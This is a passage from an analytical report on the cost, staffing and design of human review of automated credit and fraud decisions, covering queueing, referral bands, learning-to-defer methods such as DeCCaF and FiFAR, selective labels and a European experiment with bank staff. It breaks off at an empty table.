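Handling time is the weakest number in this calculation. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and we can't check it against Upstart's published key metrics, which cover the share of loans it automates but not the time its staff spend on the rest. There is better evidence from US mortgage lending, where a trade body, the Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA), has long compared how many files underwriters get through.

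Marina Walsh, in *MBA Chart of the Week*, reports that large lenders averaged 33 applications per underwriter per month in 2016, and mid-size lenders 35. If those underwriters worked the same hours as the reviewers in the example, each application took a little over three hours, or closer to four if they spent all their time on duty on cases. The underwriter count includes appraisal reviewers, validators and credit analysts, so these estimates cover the whole group's time on an application, not necessarily one person's.

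The Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Chart of the Week July 8, 2002* (2022), whose title misprints the year, covers loans that lenders make through their own loan officers and branches. It shows that the number of loans closed per underwriter per month fell from 115 in 2003 to 28 in 2021. On the example's hours, the time per closed loan rose from about 55 minutes to almost four hours. Underwriters also spend time on applications that never close, so the time per application was shorter in both years. The decline happened while lenders were buying better software. Among the possible causes, the association lists regulation, investors' changing requirements, high staff turnover and the fear of having to buy back loans that turn out to be defective. Simple refinancings had also moved to another sales channel, leaving harder files in this one.

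A €5,000 loan involves no house to value and far fewer documents, so reviewing one probably takes much less than three or four hours. If each reviewer handled 33 files a month, the lender in the example would need about 2,500 reviewers to look at every application, and 30 to answer requests from 2% of declined applicants. The mortgage series is more useful as a warning that handling time depends on what a reviewer has to check and on what a mistake costs the lender. Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence, for instance, could easily lengthen a 3-minute review to 15 minutes, or a 15-minute review to an hour.

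### What a review costs compared with what a loan earns

A budget of $90,000 a year per reviewer is probably too low for experienced staff in the United States. The median loan officer there earned $76,690 in May 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which would leave $13,310 for payroll taxes, health insurance, software, office space and supervisors. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $39,430 and the best-paid tenth more than $153,180. The category includes loan underwriters, but also people who sell loans on commission. A lender that employs junior staff, or staff in a cheaper country, might spend less. At $120,000 a year per reviewer, a 15-minute review would cost $23.53 instead of $17.65.

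How much review a lender can afford depends on the loan. Upstart, which arranges car and home-equity loans as well as personal loans, reports a company-wide contribution profit of $531.1 million for 2025, or about $355 per loan. Contribution profit is its fee revenue minus the costs of attracting borrowers, verifying their details and servicing their loans. A 15-minute review of each loan would use up 5% of it, but Upstart also has to pay for engineers, managers and much else from that money. Its net income was $53.6 million, or about $36 per loan, and the reviews would use up half of that.

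Even this understates the cost, because a lender that reviews every application also pays for reviews that do not lead to a loan. Upstart receives about five rate inquiries for each loan it makes. A 15-minute review of every inquiry would require about 1,500 reviewers and cost about $136 million a year, more than two and a half times Upstart's net income. Many of those people are only comparing rates, so reviewing every inquiry would not be sensible. But a rule that required a person to act before every decision would have to specify when an inquiry becomes an application.

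Reviews are even harder to pay for on the smallest loans. Upstart's contribution profit was 4.8% of the amount it lent. A lender that earned the same share on a $60 purchase paid in three instalments would make about $2.90. This is only an illustration, since "buy now, pay later" firms have other sources of income and other costs. A 15-minute review would cost six times what the loan earned, and even a 3-minute review would cost more than it earned. At 4.8%, a loan has to be about $366 to cover one 15-minute review.

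Independent mortgage banks and the mortgage subsidiaries of chartered banks made an average profit of $785 on each loan in 2025, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association's *Independent Mortgage Bankers Post Improved Net Production Profits in 2025* (2026). That was up from $443 the year before but below the average of $1,031 since 2008. An hour of a reviewer's time, at $71, would cost 9% of the 2025 profit on a loan.

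Mortgage lenders can afford human review mainly because their customers already pay for it. They took in $11,879 per loan in 2025 and spent $11,094 producing it. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *Chart of the Week* (2026) puts the average cost of a loan made through a lender's own loan officers at $12,209 for independent mortgage companies and $16,320 for banks and other deposit-takers. Sales were the largest item, at 60% of the total for the independents and 42% for the deposit-takers. Processing, underwriting and closing accounted for only 20%, or roughly $2,400 to $3,300 per loan. Another hour of review would add 2% or 3% to these processing, underwriting and closing costs.

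A personal-loan lender could also pass the cost on to its customers. Upstart's average loan in the last quarter of 2025 was roughly $7,000, according to its *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). An extra $17.65 is about 0.25% of that, and most borrowers would hardly notice it. On a $60 purchase, such as a pair of shoes, the same charge is 29%, which few people would pay.

Review on request avoids most of this problem because the lender can spread the cost of a few reviews over all its loans. In the worked example, 12,000 reviews cost about $212,000 a year, or 53 cents per loan if all 400,000 approved applicants take their loans. The instalment lender, earning $2.90 per loan, could cover this, although each review would still cost far more than the loan under review could bring in. The result depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of declined applicants ask for a review. If 20%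 asked, the cost would be $5.29 per loan and the lender would lose money.

Some reviews also bring in money, because the lender gains a borrower it would have turned away. The lender would recover its costs if one in 20 reviewed declines became a loan earning the typical $355. That is hard to achieve, because a lender on average only breaks even on a borrower right at its cut-off, and so gains little if the review shows that an applicant just meets it. The lender gains more if the reviewer finds a fact that puts the applicant's risk well below the limit, such as the severance agreement that would have covered the German customer's months without income.

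### Why reviewers cannot be busy all the time

At 85% utilisation, the lender pays each reviewer for 225 hours a year on duty without a case to work on. Raising utilisation to 95% would reduce the team that reviews every decline from 118 to 105 and save about $1.1 million a year, but applicants would wait longer.

Applications do not arrive at even intervals. A reviewer who has no files at ten o'clock cannot use the next hour to work on the ones that will arrive at three. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple result for one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival:

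average wait = handling time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is utilisation, and the wait is the working time that passes before a reviewer opens the file. The result assumes that cases arrive at random and that handling times vary widely, with many short cases and a few long ones. With an average handling time of 15 minutes, the average wait is 15 minutes at 50% utilisation, 60 minutes at 80% and 285 minutes at 95%. As utilisation approaches 100%, 1 − u approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

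If each case took exactly 15 minutes, the average wait would be halved, from 60 minutes to 30 and from about 285 to 142. But reviewers are there to deal with unusual cases, so a lender should not expect review times to be very uniform. They may vary more than the formula assumes, which would make the waits longer.

Some applicants wait much longer than the average. Under the same assumptions, about one in 750 waits longer than an eight-hour working day when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and almost one in five does when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time.

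### Larger teams, surges and deadlines

These waits are for a reviewer working alone. Waits are much shorter when ten reviewers share one queue, because a new case goes to whoever is free and one difficult file does not hold up everything behind it. With the same 15-minute cases, the average wait falls from 60 minutes to about 3 at 80% utilisation, and from 285 minutes to about 25 at 95%. A large lender can therefore keep its reviewers busier than a small one can for the same waiting time. It loses some of this advantage if it divides its reviewers by language, product or seniority, since a free reviewer in one group cannot then take a case from another.

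The small team in the worked example shows the opposite problem. The 12,000 requests take 3,000 hours a year, exactly the time two reviewers are on duty. Two reviewers would be at 100% utilisation, and their backlog would tend to grow. The lender has to hire a third, which lowers utilisation to 67%. Even then, the team falls behind when two of the three are away at once, because about 231 requests arrive in an average week and one person working 40 hours without a break could finish only 160.

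A surge affects a large team as well. Suppose declines rise by 30% for one month, from 50,000 to 65,000. A team of 118 can complete 59,000 reviews in a month if everyone works on cases the whole time, so it ends the month with a backlog of 6,000. When volume returns to normal, the team can review 9,000 extra cases a month and clears the backlog in about three weeks. A team of 105 costs $1.1 million a year less but normally runs at about 95% of capacity. It can complete only 52,500 reviews in the surge month, so it ends the month 12,500 cases behind and needs five months to catch up.

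Mortgage lending volumes do move this much. In July 2022, the Mortgage Bankers Association expected the number of new US mortgages to fall about 40%, from 11.3 million in 2021 to 6.7 million in 2022, after two record years. A lender that had hired for 2021 would have had too many people a year later. Consumer lenders can face surges for other reasons. For example, faulty data from a credit bureau can cause many declines and then many requests for review, all within a few days.

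How much these waits matter depends on the deadline. The GDPR gives a lender one month to answer a request, with a possible extension. A wait of 285 working minutes is less than one working day, so a team that only handles requests could be busy 95% of the time and still absorb ordinary random variation. It would need spare staff mainly to cover surges and absences. If a person has to act before every decision, an applicant who expected an answer in seconds may not wait even an hour, so the lender has to keep more reviewers free. Fraud alerts often leave even less time.

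The 85% in the formula is therefore a choice that depends on team size and the promised response time. If a lender sets its staffing by the yearly average and misses its deadlines in a busy month, that staffing method may be the cause.

### Finding and training reviewers

The number of people who could do this work is limited. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 283,000 loan officers in the United States in 2025, and many of them spend much of their time selling loans and guiding customers through the process. The bureau expects the number of jobs to grow by only 1% by 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations, partly because banks are closing branches and technology is making lending more productive. It still projects about 17,100 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or move to other occupations.

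The 196 reviewers in the worked example would not strain this market. But 100 lenders of the same size would need 19,600 reviewers to spend 15 minutes on every application, which is more than a year's openings in the occupation. They would need about 235 in total to answer requests from 2% of declined applicants. So if a rule required review of every application, the industry could run short of reviewers even if each lender were willing to pay for them.

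New reviewers also need time to learn. Loan officers typically receive training during their first few months in the job, so a lender that starts hiring when a one-month surge begins won't have trained staff until the surge is over. Lenders that expect surges need staff in other departments, such as sales or collections, who already know the work and can switch to reviewing at short notice.

Turnover raises the number further. The bureau's projection implies that openings each year equal about 6% of all loan officer jobs, not counting moves from one lender to another. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of reviewers leave each year and the lender takes six months to find and train each replacement. At any time, about 7.5% of posts will be empty or held by someone still learning, so the lender needs 128 posts to have 118 working reviewers.

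### Fewer people for each loan

Lenders have been telling investors that they need fewer staff for the same volume. Upstart said the value of its loans grew 86% in 2025 while its headcount grew 18%. Its spending on verifying borrowers and servicing loans fell from about $185 per loan in 2024 to $109 in 2025. Smaller loans may explain part of the drop, and the figures do not separate verification from servicing. Some manual work is also moving to software. In the last quarter of 2025, Upstart introduced its first AI voice systems for cases that require verification by phone.

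The finance chief of Rocket, a large US mortgage lender, said in Rocket Companies' *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company could now originate up to $300 billion of loans a year, twice its 2024 capacity, with several hundred fewer production staff. Rocket also reported that loans closed per team member were 75% higher in March 2026 than two years before. However, "team members" includes more staff than underwriters, and a single busy month raises any measure of output per person.

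In Rocket Companies' *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the company also said that reviewing a home purchase agreement used to take more than 80 manual steps, and that an AI system had cut the processing time by 80% and was saving more than 150,000 staff hours a year. The lender in the worked example would need 150,000 hours to spend 15 minutes reviewing each of its 600,000 declines. If such savings are real, automation could free enough time for a great deal of human review. Rocket, however, presents the time as extra capacity to make loans.

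According to an unofficial transcript, Rocket Companies' *RKT Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the company also said that a system for mortgage brokers does in under 15 minutes what used to take four hours. The system verifies documents, confirms eligibility and writes summaries. Four hours is close to the time per file that the mortgage association's figures imply, but Rocket did not make clear whether it meant an employee's working time or the time a broker waits for an answer. Only a cut in working time would reduce the number of reviewers in the formula.

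The industry as a whole had not seen comparable gains by the autumn of 2025. According to National Mortgage News' *MBA cautions lenders of falling productivity, pull-through* (2025), Walsh told a conference that October that productivity was lower than in 2018. She attributed this to work on applications that never closed, rather than to employees becoming less efficient. Borrowers were applying to several lenders and walking away from most of them. In the first half of 2025, banks and other deposit-takers closed only 55% of their mortgage applications, and other lenders 69%. Rocket's more recent figures, for 2026, may show what a heavy spender on AI can achieve before its competitors do, but they come from the company itself, which has an obvious interest in impressing investors.

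Software that prepares files could shorten a review without making it worse, for instance by finding the relevant month in a bank statement. But it could also lead the reviewer to read a summary instead of the primary evidence that Colorado's law calls for.

As software takes over routine cases, lenders may also find it harder to keep people who can review the difficult ones. Underwriters have traditionally learned from ordinary applications what a sound borrower's finances look like and how small irregularities usually turn out. A reviewer who sees only declined applicants who complain gets an unrepresentative sample of borrowers. She also can't learn from her refusals, because nobody finds out whether those applicants would have repaid. Her judgement would probably suffer over time. A lender could counter this by also giving reviewers some referrals and ordinary approved cases, but the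 staffing formula would have to include that time.

Staffing these reviews may be hardest for small lenders. With the same rates as in the example, a lender with 20,000 applications a year would decline 12,000 people and receive 240 requests for review, or fewer than five a week. Those requests would take 60 hours a year, about 5% of the time one reviewer has for cases. The lender would still need one person trained for this work and another to cover holidays, and neither would get much practice. At a small bank or credit union, loan officers who still do their own underwriting can also handle the requests. A small online lender with no underwriters might pay an outside firm that reviews cases for several lenders, but it would have to give that firm's staff the authority to change its decisions.

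## Choosing which cases go to a reviewer

A team of 20 reviewers who spend 15 minutes on each case can review 102,000 applications a year. That is about a tenth of what the lender in the worked example receives, so the lender has to choose which ones they review. Most methods for choosing start with the score, and some also use the reviewers' skill, the cost of each kind of mistake and the length of the queue.

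### A band around the cut-off

The simplest method is to refer every application whose estimated risk is within a certain distance of the cut-off, much as the yellow light does in German banks. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, trace the idea to work in 1970 by C. K. Chow, who studied prediction systems that leave uncertain cases undecided. The number of referrals depends on the width of the band and on how crowded the scores are there:

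referrals = applications × share of applications per percentage point of risk × width of the band in points

Suppose, for illustration, that the lender's cut-off is a 12% risk of default, and that 35,000 of its 1,000,000 applications fall into each one-point band of risk between 8% and 16%.

| Band of estimated risk | Referrals a year | Reviewers at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 11% to 13% | 70,000 | 14 |
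| 10% to 14% | 140,000 | 27 |
| 8% to 16% | 280,000 | 55 |

The woman with the 15% risk would go to a reviewer only if the lender used the widest band. In practice a lender is more likely to choose the band based on how many reviewers it has. With 20 reviewers, it can review everyone in a band just under three percentage points wide, roughly from 10.5% to 13.5%. If its applicants were mostly very safe or very risky, with only 0.5% of them in each percentage point between 8% and 16%, the same 20 reviewers could cover that whole range and have time left over.

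The band does not have to be symmetrical, and this lender has more reason to extend it into the declines than into the approvals. In the earlier figures, a repaid loan earns €600 and a default costs €4,400. A reviewer who was always right would save the lender an average of p × €4,400 on an application that the software would approve, and (1 − p) × €600 on one that it would decline. Both come to €528 at the cut-off. The saving falls to €220 for an approval at 5% risk, but only to €420 for a decline at 30%. These amounts are upper limits, since no reviewer is always right, and applicants at 30% may seldom have an explanation that a reviewer can check.

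A fixed band also ignores the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best rule for a system that can either accept a model's answer or send the case to busy experts. It should refer a case only if

chance that the model is wrong × cost of the error > cost of the review + cost of the extra waiting it causes

The last term grows with the backlog, so the band should narrow when reviewers fall behind. The researchers tested their version on mathematical and medical questions that a language model had answered, and assumed the experts were always correct. For a lender, the same rule would keep a surge in applications from causing months of delay. But an applicant who would get a reviewer in a quiet week might get an automatic decline in a busy one, and the lender would find that hard to justify to her.

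### Estimating who is likelier to be wrong

A referral band sends a reviewer the cases that are difficult for the model, but they may be just as difficult for the reviewer. If the model is right 60% of the time on some type of application and the reviewer is right 55% of the time, a referral costs money and makes the decision slightly less likely to be right. The reviewer's time would do more good on a type where the model is right 80% of the time and the reviewer 95%, even though the model is more confident there.

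Learning to defer, a method David Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, is meant to find such cases. It trains software to choose whether the model or a person decides each case. Training minimises the sum of the model's errors on the cases it keeps, the person's errors on the cases she receives, and a fixed penalty for each referral.

Leitão and colleagues, mostly at the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, explain why this is difficult to use in practice. Standard versions need a person's decision on every past case in the training data, and versions for teams need every team member's decision on every case. A fraud team that reviews perhaps 5% of purchases does not have this data. Many versions also train the model and the referral rule together, which makes the model worse at the cases that would normally go to a person. The model still has to decide those cases when reviewers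 are away. The software also considers one case at a time, so it would send everything to the best analyst, even if that was more work than she could do in a year.

### How DeCCaF assigns cases

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that addresses several of these problems. They designed it for fraud alerts, but a lender could organise credit referrals in the same way.

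The method first trains a model to estimate the probability that an application is fraudulent. It then trains a second model on the team's past decisions to estimate, from the details of a case and the identity of an analyst, the probability that the analyst would decide the case correctly. Each past case needs a decision from only one analyst, because the second model learns from the whole team at once and adjusts for the individual.

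In the main version of the test, missing a fraud counts as about 17.5 times as bad as rejecting an honest applicant. Training for both models therefore weights mistakes on fraudulent cases more heavily than mistakes on honest ones, by the same ratio.

The lender then divides its cases into batches, such as a day's alerts, and sets the number that each analyst can take. For every case in the batch, the software now has an estimated probability of a correct decision for each analyst and for the model. It looks for the assignment that makes the sum of these probabilities as large as possible:

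maximise the sum of P(correct | case i, decision-maker a) × A(i, a)

A(i, a) is 1 if decision-maker a gets case i, and 0 otherwise. Each case must go to exactly one decision-maker, and each analyst must receive exactly the number of cases set for her.

Assigning a whole batch of alerts together helps because the best reviewer for one alert may be more useful on another. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first of two alerts and 90% on the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Each has time for one. Software that works through the list in order gives the first alert to Ana, who is better at it, and the second to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. If Ben takes the first and Ana the second, the expected number is 1.80. With hundreds of alerts and a whole team, there are too many combinations to try, so the researchers used a free optimisation program from Google.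 They found that running it for more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

### What the DeCCaF tests found

The tests used synthetic analysts rather than real ones. Alves and colleagues started with a public set of one million artificial bank account applications, generated from real, anonymised ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model screened the applications, and any it did not flag counted as accepted. The researchers then created the analysts in teams of nine. To produce each analyst's decision, a formula took the correct answer and reversed it with a probability that depended on the application's details and the alert model's score.

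The experiments combined two alert rates with three cost ratios to make six scenarios, each with 25 variations. In most variations the analysts had unequal workloads, but on average the analysts and the model each handled a tenth of the alerts. The table gives the cost of errors per 100 alerts at the main cost ratio, counting one missed fraud as 1. Its two columns differ in the share of honest applicants the alert model flagged.

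| Who decides the alerts | 5% of honest applicants flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: reject every alert | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The model alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and model, assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and model, older learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and model, DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

The paper reports an average reduction of 8.4% in the cost of errors. Averaging the differences across its six scenarios gives a reduction of about 9% against the older method and 13% against random assignment. But in the scenario with the lower alert rate and the lowest cost for false alarms, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 variations, which is too close to chance to count as a difference. At that cost ratio, the model of the analysts' mistakes was worse than chance at ranking how likely they were to be right.

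The tests show that software can often detect differences in what analysts are good at from about 2,900 past decisions per person, if those differences depend on the data on file. The table is not good evidence that people improve fraud decisions. That benefit is largely an assumption, because the researchers built the simulated analysts so that, on average, their decisions cost less than rejecting every alert.

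The paper also points out that a highly skilled analyst would get the hardest cases, make more mistakes and look worse in her appraisal. The researchers suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide data for retraining the system.

### When the simple band did better

A year earlier, much the same group had published *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), a larger test set that combined the same artificial bank applications with 50 synthetic analysts. Some analysts relied heavily on the model's score, some used only a few details of each application, and some were more likely to wrongly reject older customers. The test set's 300 scenarios varied the share of cases open to review, the batch size, the number of absent analysts and the make-up of the team.

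The simplest method compared resembles a referral band. The software declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sent the next highest-scoring ones to randomly chosen analysts until the analysts had no time left, and accepted the rest. With a mixed team, this lowered the cost of errors from 918 to between 746 and 768, or by 16% to 19%. Two methods that estimated each analyst's mistakes did worse, at 765 to 790. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds for good estimates. The more thorough of these two methods did best when all the analysts had simple, predictable habits.

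The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because DeCCaF trained on cost-weighted data and chose its cases differently. But a lender with little data on its reviewers may do better with a plain band, and should at least run one for comparison.

The cost of simple referral also depended on the type of analyst. It was about 740 with standard analysts and about 815 with those who leaned on the model's score, even though all the groups had similar overall error rates. Analysts who lean on the score tend to repeat the model's mistakes, so they can't correct many of them.

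### Tests with real people

Simulated analysts are common in this field because real decisions are scarce. When Alves and colleagues looked for public data with enough identifiable decisions to train such a system for a team, they found two sets, one of 4,374 chest X-rays and one of 1,471 tweets. Since then, Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) have published the assessments of 227 professional radiologists on 324 past cases in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used real people's labels for small photographs, but grouped them into three "experts" and added artificial errors to make the experts differ.

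In the most relevant experiment, people checked facts online. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people, who could also see the AI's prediction. Showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. These results support the simple band more than the elaborate alternatives. However, none of these studies used loan applications, and a reviewer can't look up whether an applicant will repay the way a fact-checker can look up a claim.

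### Mistakes the model is sure about

All these methods rely on an estimate of where the model is likely to be wrong, and that estimate can also be wrong. The German customer with the severance pay was a clear red, so a rule that sent only cases in a band around the cut-off to a reviewer would have left that case out. In the simulated fraud tests, analysts never saw frauds with low scores.

Such errors can persist for years, because a system that learns from its reviewers gets no information about cases it does not refer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe the same problem on social media platforms, where people review only the posts that an algorithm selects. Saketos and colleagues show how the problem can become permanent. If the model happens to be right in the first few reviewed cases of some type, the system stops referring that type and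 never gets the reviews that would show those early results were luck.

Their remedy is to assume the lowest accuracy compatible with the evidence. For a run of 50,000 cases, their formula treats nine correct answers out of ten as an accuracy of about 16%, and 900 out of 1,000 as about 84%. The system therefore refers many cases at first and fewer as reviews accumulate. This takes up reviewers' time early on, and it works only if a review reveals the right answer. In lending, a review cannot reveal whether a borrower will repay.

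### Repayments that nobody observes

A lender eventually finds out whether its decision was right only when it approves the loan. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the lender's own decisions select which outcomes ("labels") it sees.

The problem affects reviewers as well as models. A lender that estimated its reviewers' accuracy from known outcomes would be judging them only on the loans they approved, and would miss the good customers they turned away. DeCCaF avoids this in testing because its artificial data include the correct answer for every application, even those the analysts rejected, but a real lender doesn't have those answers for the applications it declines.

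Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied small loans in Spain by Monedo, a lender that some of them had worked for. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have declined. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those it accepted in the usual way. The scoring therefore helped Monedo avoid bad loans, but Monedo also turned away people who would have repaid. It had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of those borrowers also fell at least three months behind, about 73% to 84% of the people it declined would have done so too, and the remaining 16% to 27% would have repaid.

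A lender that tests its model only on accepted loans can also greatly underestimate how many future loans will go bad. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test predicted that 1.4% would, but about 21% did.

Lenders have long tried to guess how declined applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. Assuming that they would all have defaulted gave the worst results of the ten approaches in the Monedo comparison. The researchers' own method did best, but it added only $2.97 of profit on an average loan of $375. A second method, which uses estimates for declined applicants to decide how many people to accept, added $29.27 per loan. Both methods require the lender to keep data on people it has turned away, which raises privacy questions.

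Overrides make these guesses harder. If a reviewer declines someone because of a fact not in the model's data, that data will not show why the person is missing from the repayment records. Reviewers can help by recording their reasons in a form the lender can analyse.

### People with thin credit files

A credit file is thin if it contains few entries, as is common for young people and recent immigrants. Two applicants can both have an estimated risk of 12%, one based on ten years of repayments and the other on a single phone contract. A risk band treats them alike, although the second estimate is much less certain and a few bank statements could change it considerably.

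When an applicant has a thin credit file, their risk score tends to stay close to the average for similar applicants. If that average is near the cut-off, people with thin files go to a reviewer more often than others, wait longer and have to send in more documents. If the average is well above the cut-off, the software declines most of them without a referral. This is worse for them, since they may have the most to gain from a review.

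Leitão and colleagues warn that referral systems can make existing bias worse if their designers ignore fairness. The FiFAR results include an example involving age. The model alone wrongly rejected customers aged 50 and over about three times as often as younger customers. Simple referral to the mixed team raised this to about 3.4 times, and referral to a team made up only of analysts biased against older customers raised it to between four and five times. The researchers built in that bias, so the figures are little evidence of how real staff behave. But they show that referral can reduce the total cost of errors while worsening one group's position relative to others.

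A lender can add a second reason for referral, such as a credit file with fewer than a set number of entries. In the worked example, referring another 100,000 applicants a year for this reason would require about 20 more reviewers. The lender could reduce the number of extra reviewers by having software first ask these applicants for bank statements and score them again.

### What random referrals and approvals cost

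Random referral is the cheapest way to find confident mistakes. With a band from 10% to 14%, the lender in the example declines about 530,000 people whose risk is above it. Reviewing a random 1% of them takes one reviewer and costs about $94,000 a year. The review helps few applicants directly, but after several similar cases a reviewer may notice that the system has no category for severance pay. The lender can then refer everyone in that situation. It can also use the sample to measure error rates.

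Distributing some of the cases within the band randomly among reviewers costs even less. If two reviewers receive comparable cases and approve the same share, the one whose borrowers default less often is probably the better judge. The lender can see this without knowing what happened to the applicants the reviewers declined.

Neither method shows whether a declined applicant would have repaid. To find out, the lender has to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise decline. In the worked example, the average loss on such a loan is €5,000 × p − €600, where p is the probability of default. A thousand loans to people with a 14% risk of default would cost about €100,000, and a thousand to people with a 30% risk about €900,000. Under the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assume, and if the lender lost half the amount owed in each default, Monedo's experiment would have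 cost about $80 per loan, or $158,000 in total.

The experiment also harms borrowers who end up with debts they cannot repay. Under the EU rule that a borrower must be likely to meet her obligations, a lender could probably defend random approvals at a default risk of 14% or 15%, but could hardly defend them in a group where it expects most people to default. So it can run the experiment close to the cut-off, where it already refers many cases for review, but has to rely on reviewers' opinions for the rejected applicants with the highest predicted risk.

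## What a reviewer adds, and how speed changes it

A review costs the lender money, and the reviewer may confirm the refusal of someone who would have repaid or approve someone who later defaults. Whether reviews leave the lender better off depends on how often each mistake happens.

### What one review is worth to the lender

On average, the lender's gain from reviewing one decline is

gain = p × s × B − (1 − p) × f × L − c

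Here p is the share of reviewed applicants whom the lender wrongly declined, meaning they would have repaid. The reviewer approves a share s of them, and each of those loans earns the lender a profit of B. The other applicants would have defaulted. The reviewer wrongly approves a share f of them, and each of those loans costs the lender L. The review itself costs c.

Suppose p is 5%, s is 60% and f is 3%. Of 1,000 declined applicants, 50 would have repaid, and the reviewer approves 30 of them. The other 950 would have defaulted, and she approves 28.5 of those. She is 20 times as likely to approve a good borrower as a bad one, yet almost half the people she approves will default, because so few of the declined applicants were good borrowers.

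Suppose that a good loan earns $200 and that a review costs $17.65, the price of 15 minutes in the staffing example. The 30 rescued borrowers bring in $6,000, but the 1,000 reviews cost $17,650. Even if the reviewer never approved a bad borrower, p would have to be about 14.7%, or 17.65 / (0.6 × 200), for the lender to break even.

Bad loans raise that threshold substantially. With a cut-off at 12% risk, as in the earlier example, a margin of $200 implies a loss of about $1,467 on each default, so one bad loan cancels the profit on about seven good ones. The 28.5 bad loans would cost the lender about $41,800, leaving it with a loss of about $53 on each review. If f stays at 3%, p has to exceed 38% for the lender to gain anything.

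The value of p depends on which declined applications a reviewer sees, which is why referral helps. At Monedo, a Spanish lender that approved some applicants at random, roughly 16% to 27% of the applicants it normally turned away would have repaid. Among applicants just beyond a 12% cut-off, more than 85% would repay. The table gives the lender's average gain or loss per review for three imaginary reviewers, who each approve 60% of the good borrowers they see.

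| Share of reviewed applicants who would have repaid | Reviewer approves 3% of bad borrowers | Reviewer approves 30% of bad borrowers | Reviewer approves 60% of bad borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$53 | −$430 | −$848 |
| 25% | −$21 | −$318 | −$648 |
| 50% | +$20 | −$178 | −$398 |
| 85% | +$78 | +$18 | −$48 |

The formula leaves out the effect on borrowers. Someone wrongly refused a loan may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, or go without the car she needs to get to work. With p at 5% and a reviewer who never approves a bad borrower, the lender loses $11.65 per review, and three wrongly refused people in every 100 reviewed get loans. The review would still be worth its cost to lender and borrowers together if approval were worth at least $388 to each of those three. But approval can also hurt a borrower, since one who defaults ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record.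 A full account would subtract that harm for each of the 28.5 bad loans.

### Correcting a fact or second-guessing a score

The reviewer in the last column of the table can't tell good borrowers from bad ones, and she loses the lender money in every row. Other numbers would give the same result, because a lender sets its cut-off where the average loan beyond it starts to lose money. Anyone who approves a random selection of declined applicants will therefore lose money. To add anything, a reviewer has to know something the score doesn't already reflect.

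The German bank customer with the severance agreement gave his adviser exactly that. Few people who were going to default could produce such a document, so a reviewer who asks for one can have a high s and a low f.

By contrast, the data on the woman with the 15% risk are correct, and the reviewer sees the same income, debts and missed payments that the software used. The reviewer may feel that she is more reliable than her score suggests. If that feeling adds no information about repayment beyond the score, s equals f. Near the cut-off, 85 of 100 such applicants repay, so the reviewer will see most approvals turn out well. The reviewer may take this as proof of good judgement, although the lender loses an average of about $50 on each approval before paying for the review.

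When the problem is a false entry, the reviewer can often correct it and have the software recalculate the score, so that the applicant faces the same cut-off as everybody else. This would not have helped the man with the severance pay, because the system had no field for severance pay. A reviewer has to weigh such a fact herself. Researchers use the term "soft information" for facts like this that are hard to put into a standard form. Other examples are a firm's reputation among its customers and a relative's promise to help with repayments. Most of the research on lending is about, directly or indirectly, whether people use soft information well enough to make up for the mistakes they add.

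### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The largest experiment on human oversight of lending software in Europe gave participants almost no soft information. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) ran it with bank and human resources staff for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, and reported it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

The researchers needed "applicants" whose true behaviour they knew, so in February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy to play a trust game. Each player received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and could then send back any amount. Players returned 108 points on average. They also added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which measured performance for the hiring half of the experiment.

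The team then trained software to predict from personal details who would repay well. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out the last two. For lending, the generic model was right about 92% of the time and the fair one about 85%.

In the summer of 2023, 705 banking and 706 HR professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some with advice from the fair AI, and some with advice from the generic AI. Those with advice saw an overall grade for each applicant and a plus or minus for each characteristic. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had sent back.

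The professionals followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI equally often, and did not follow either very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also rated the two versions as equally fair.

Gaudeul and colleagues report loan repayments separately. The table shows the average number of points applicants sent back from a loan of 100.

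| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
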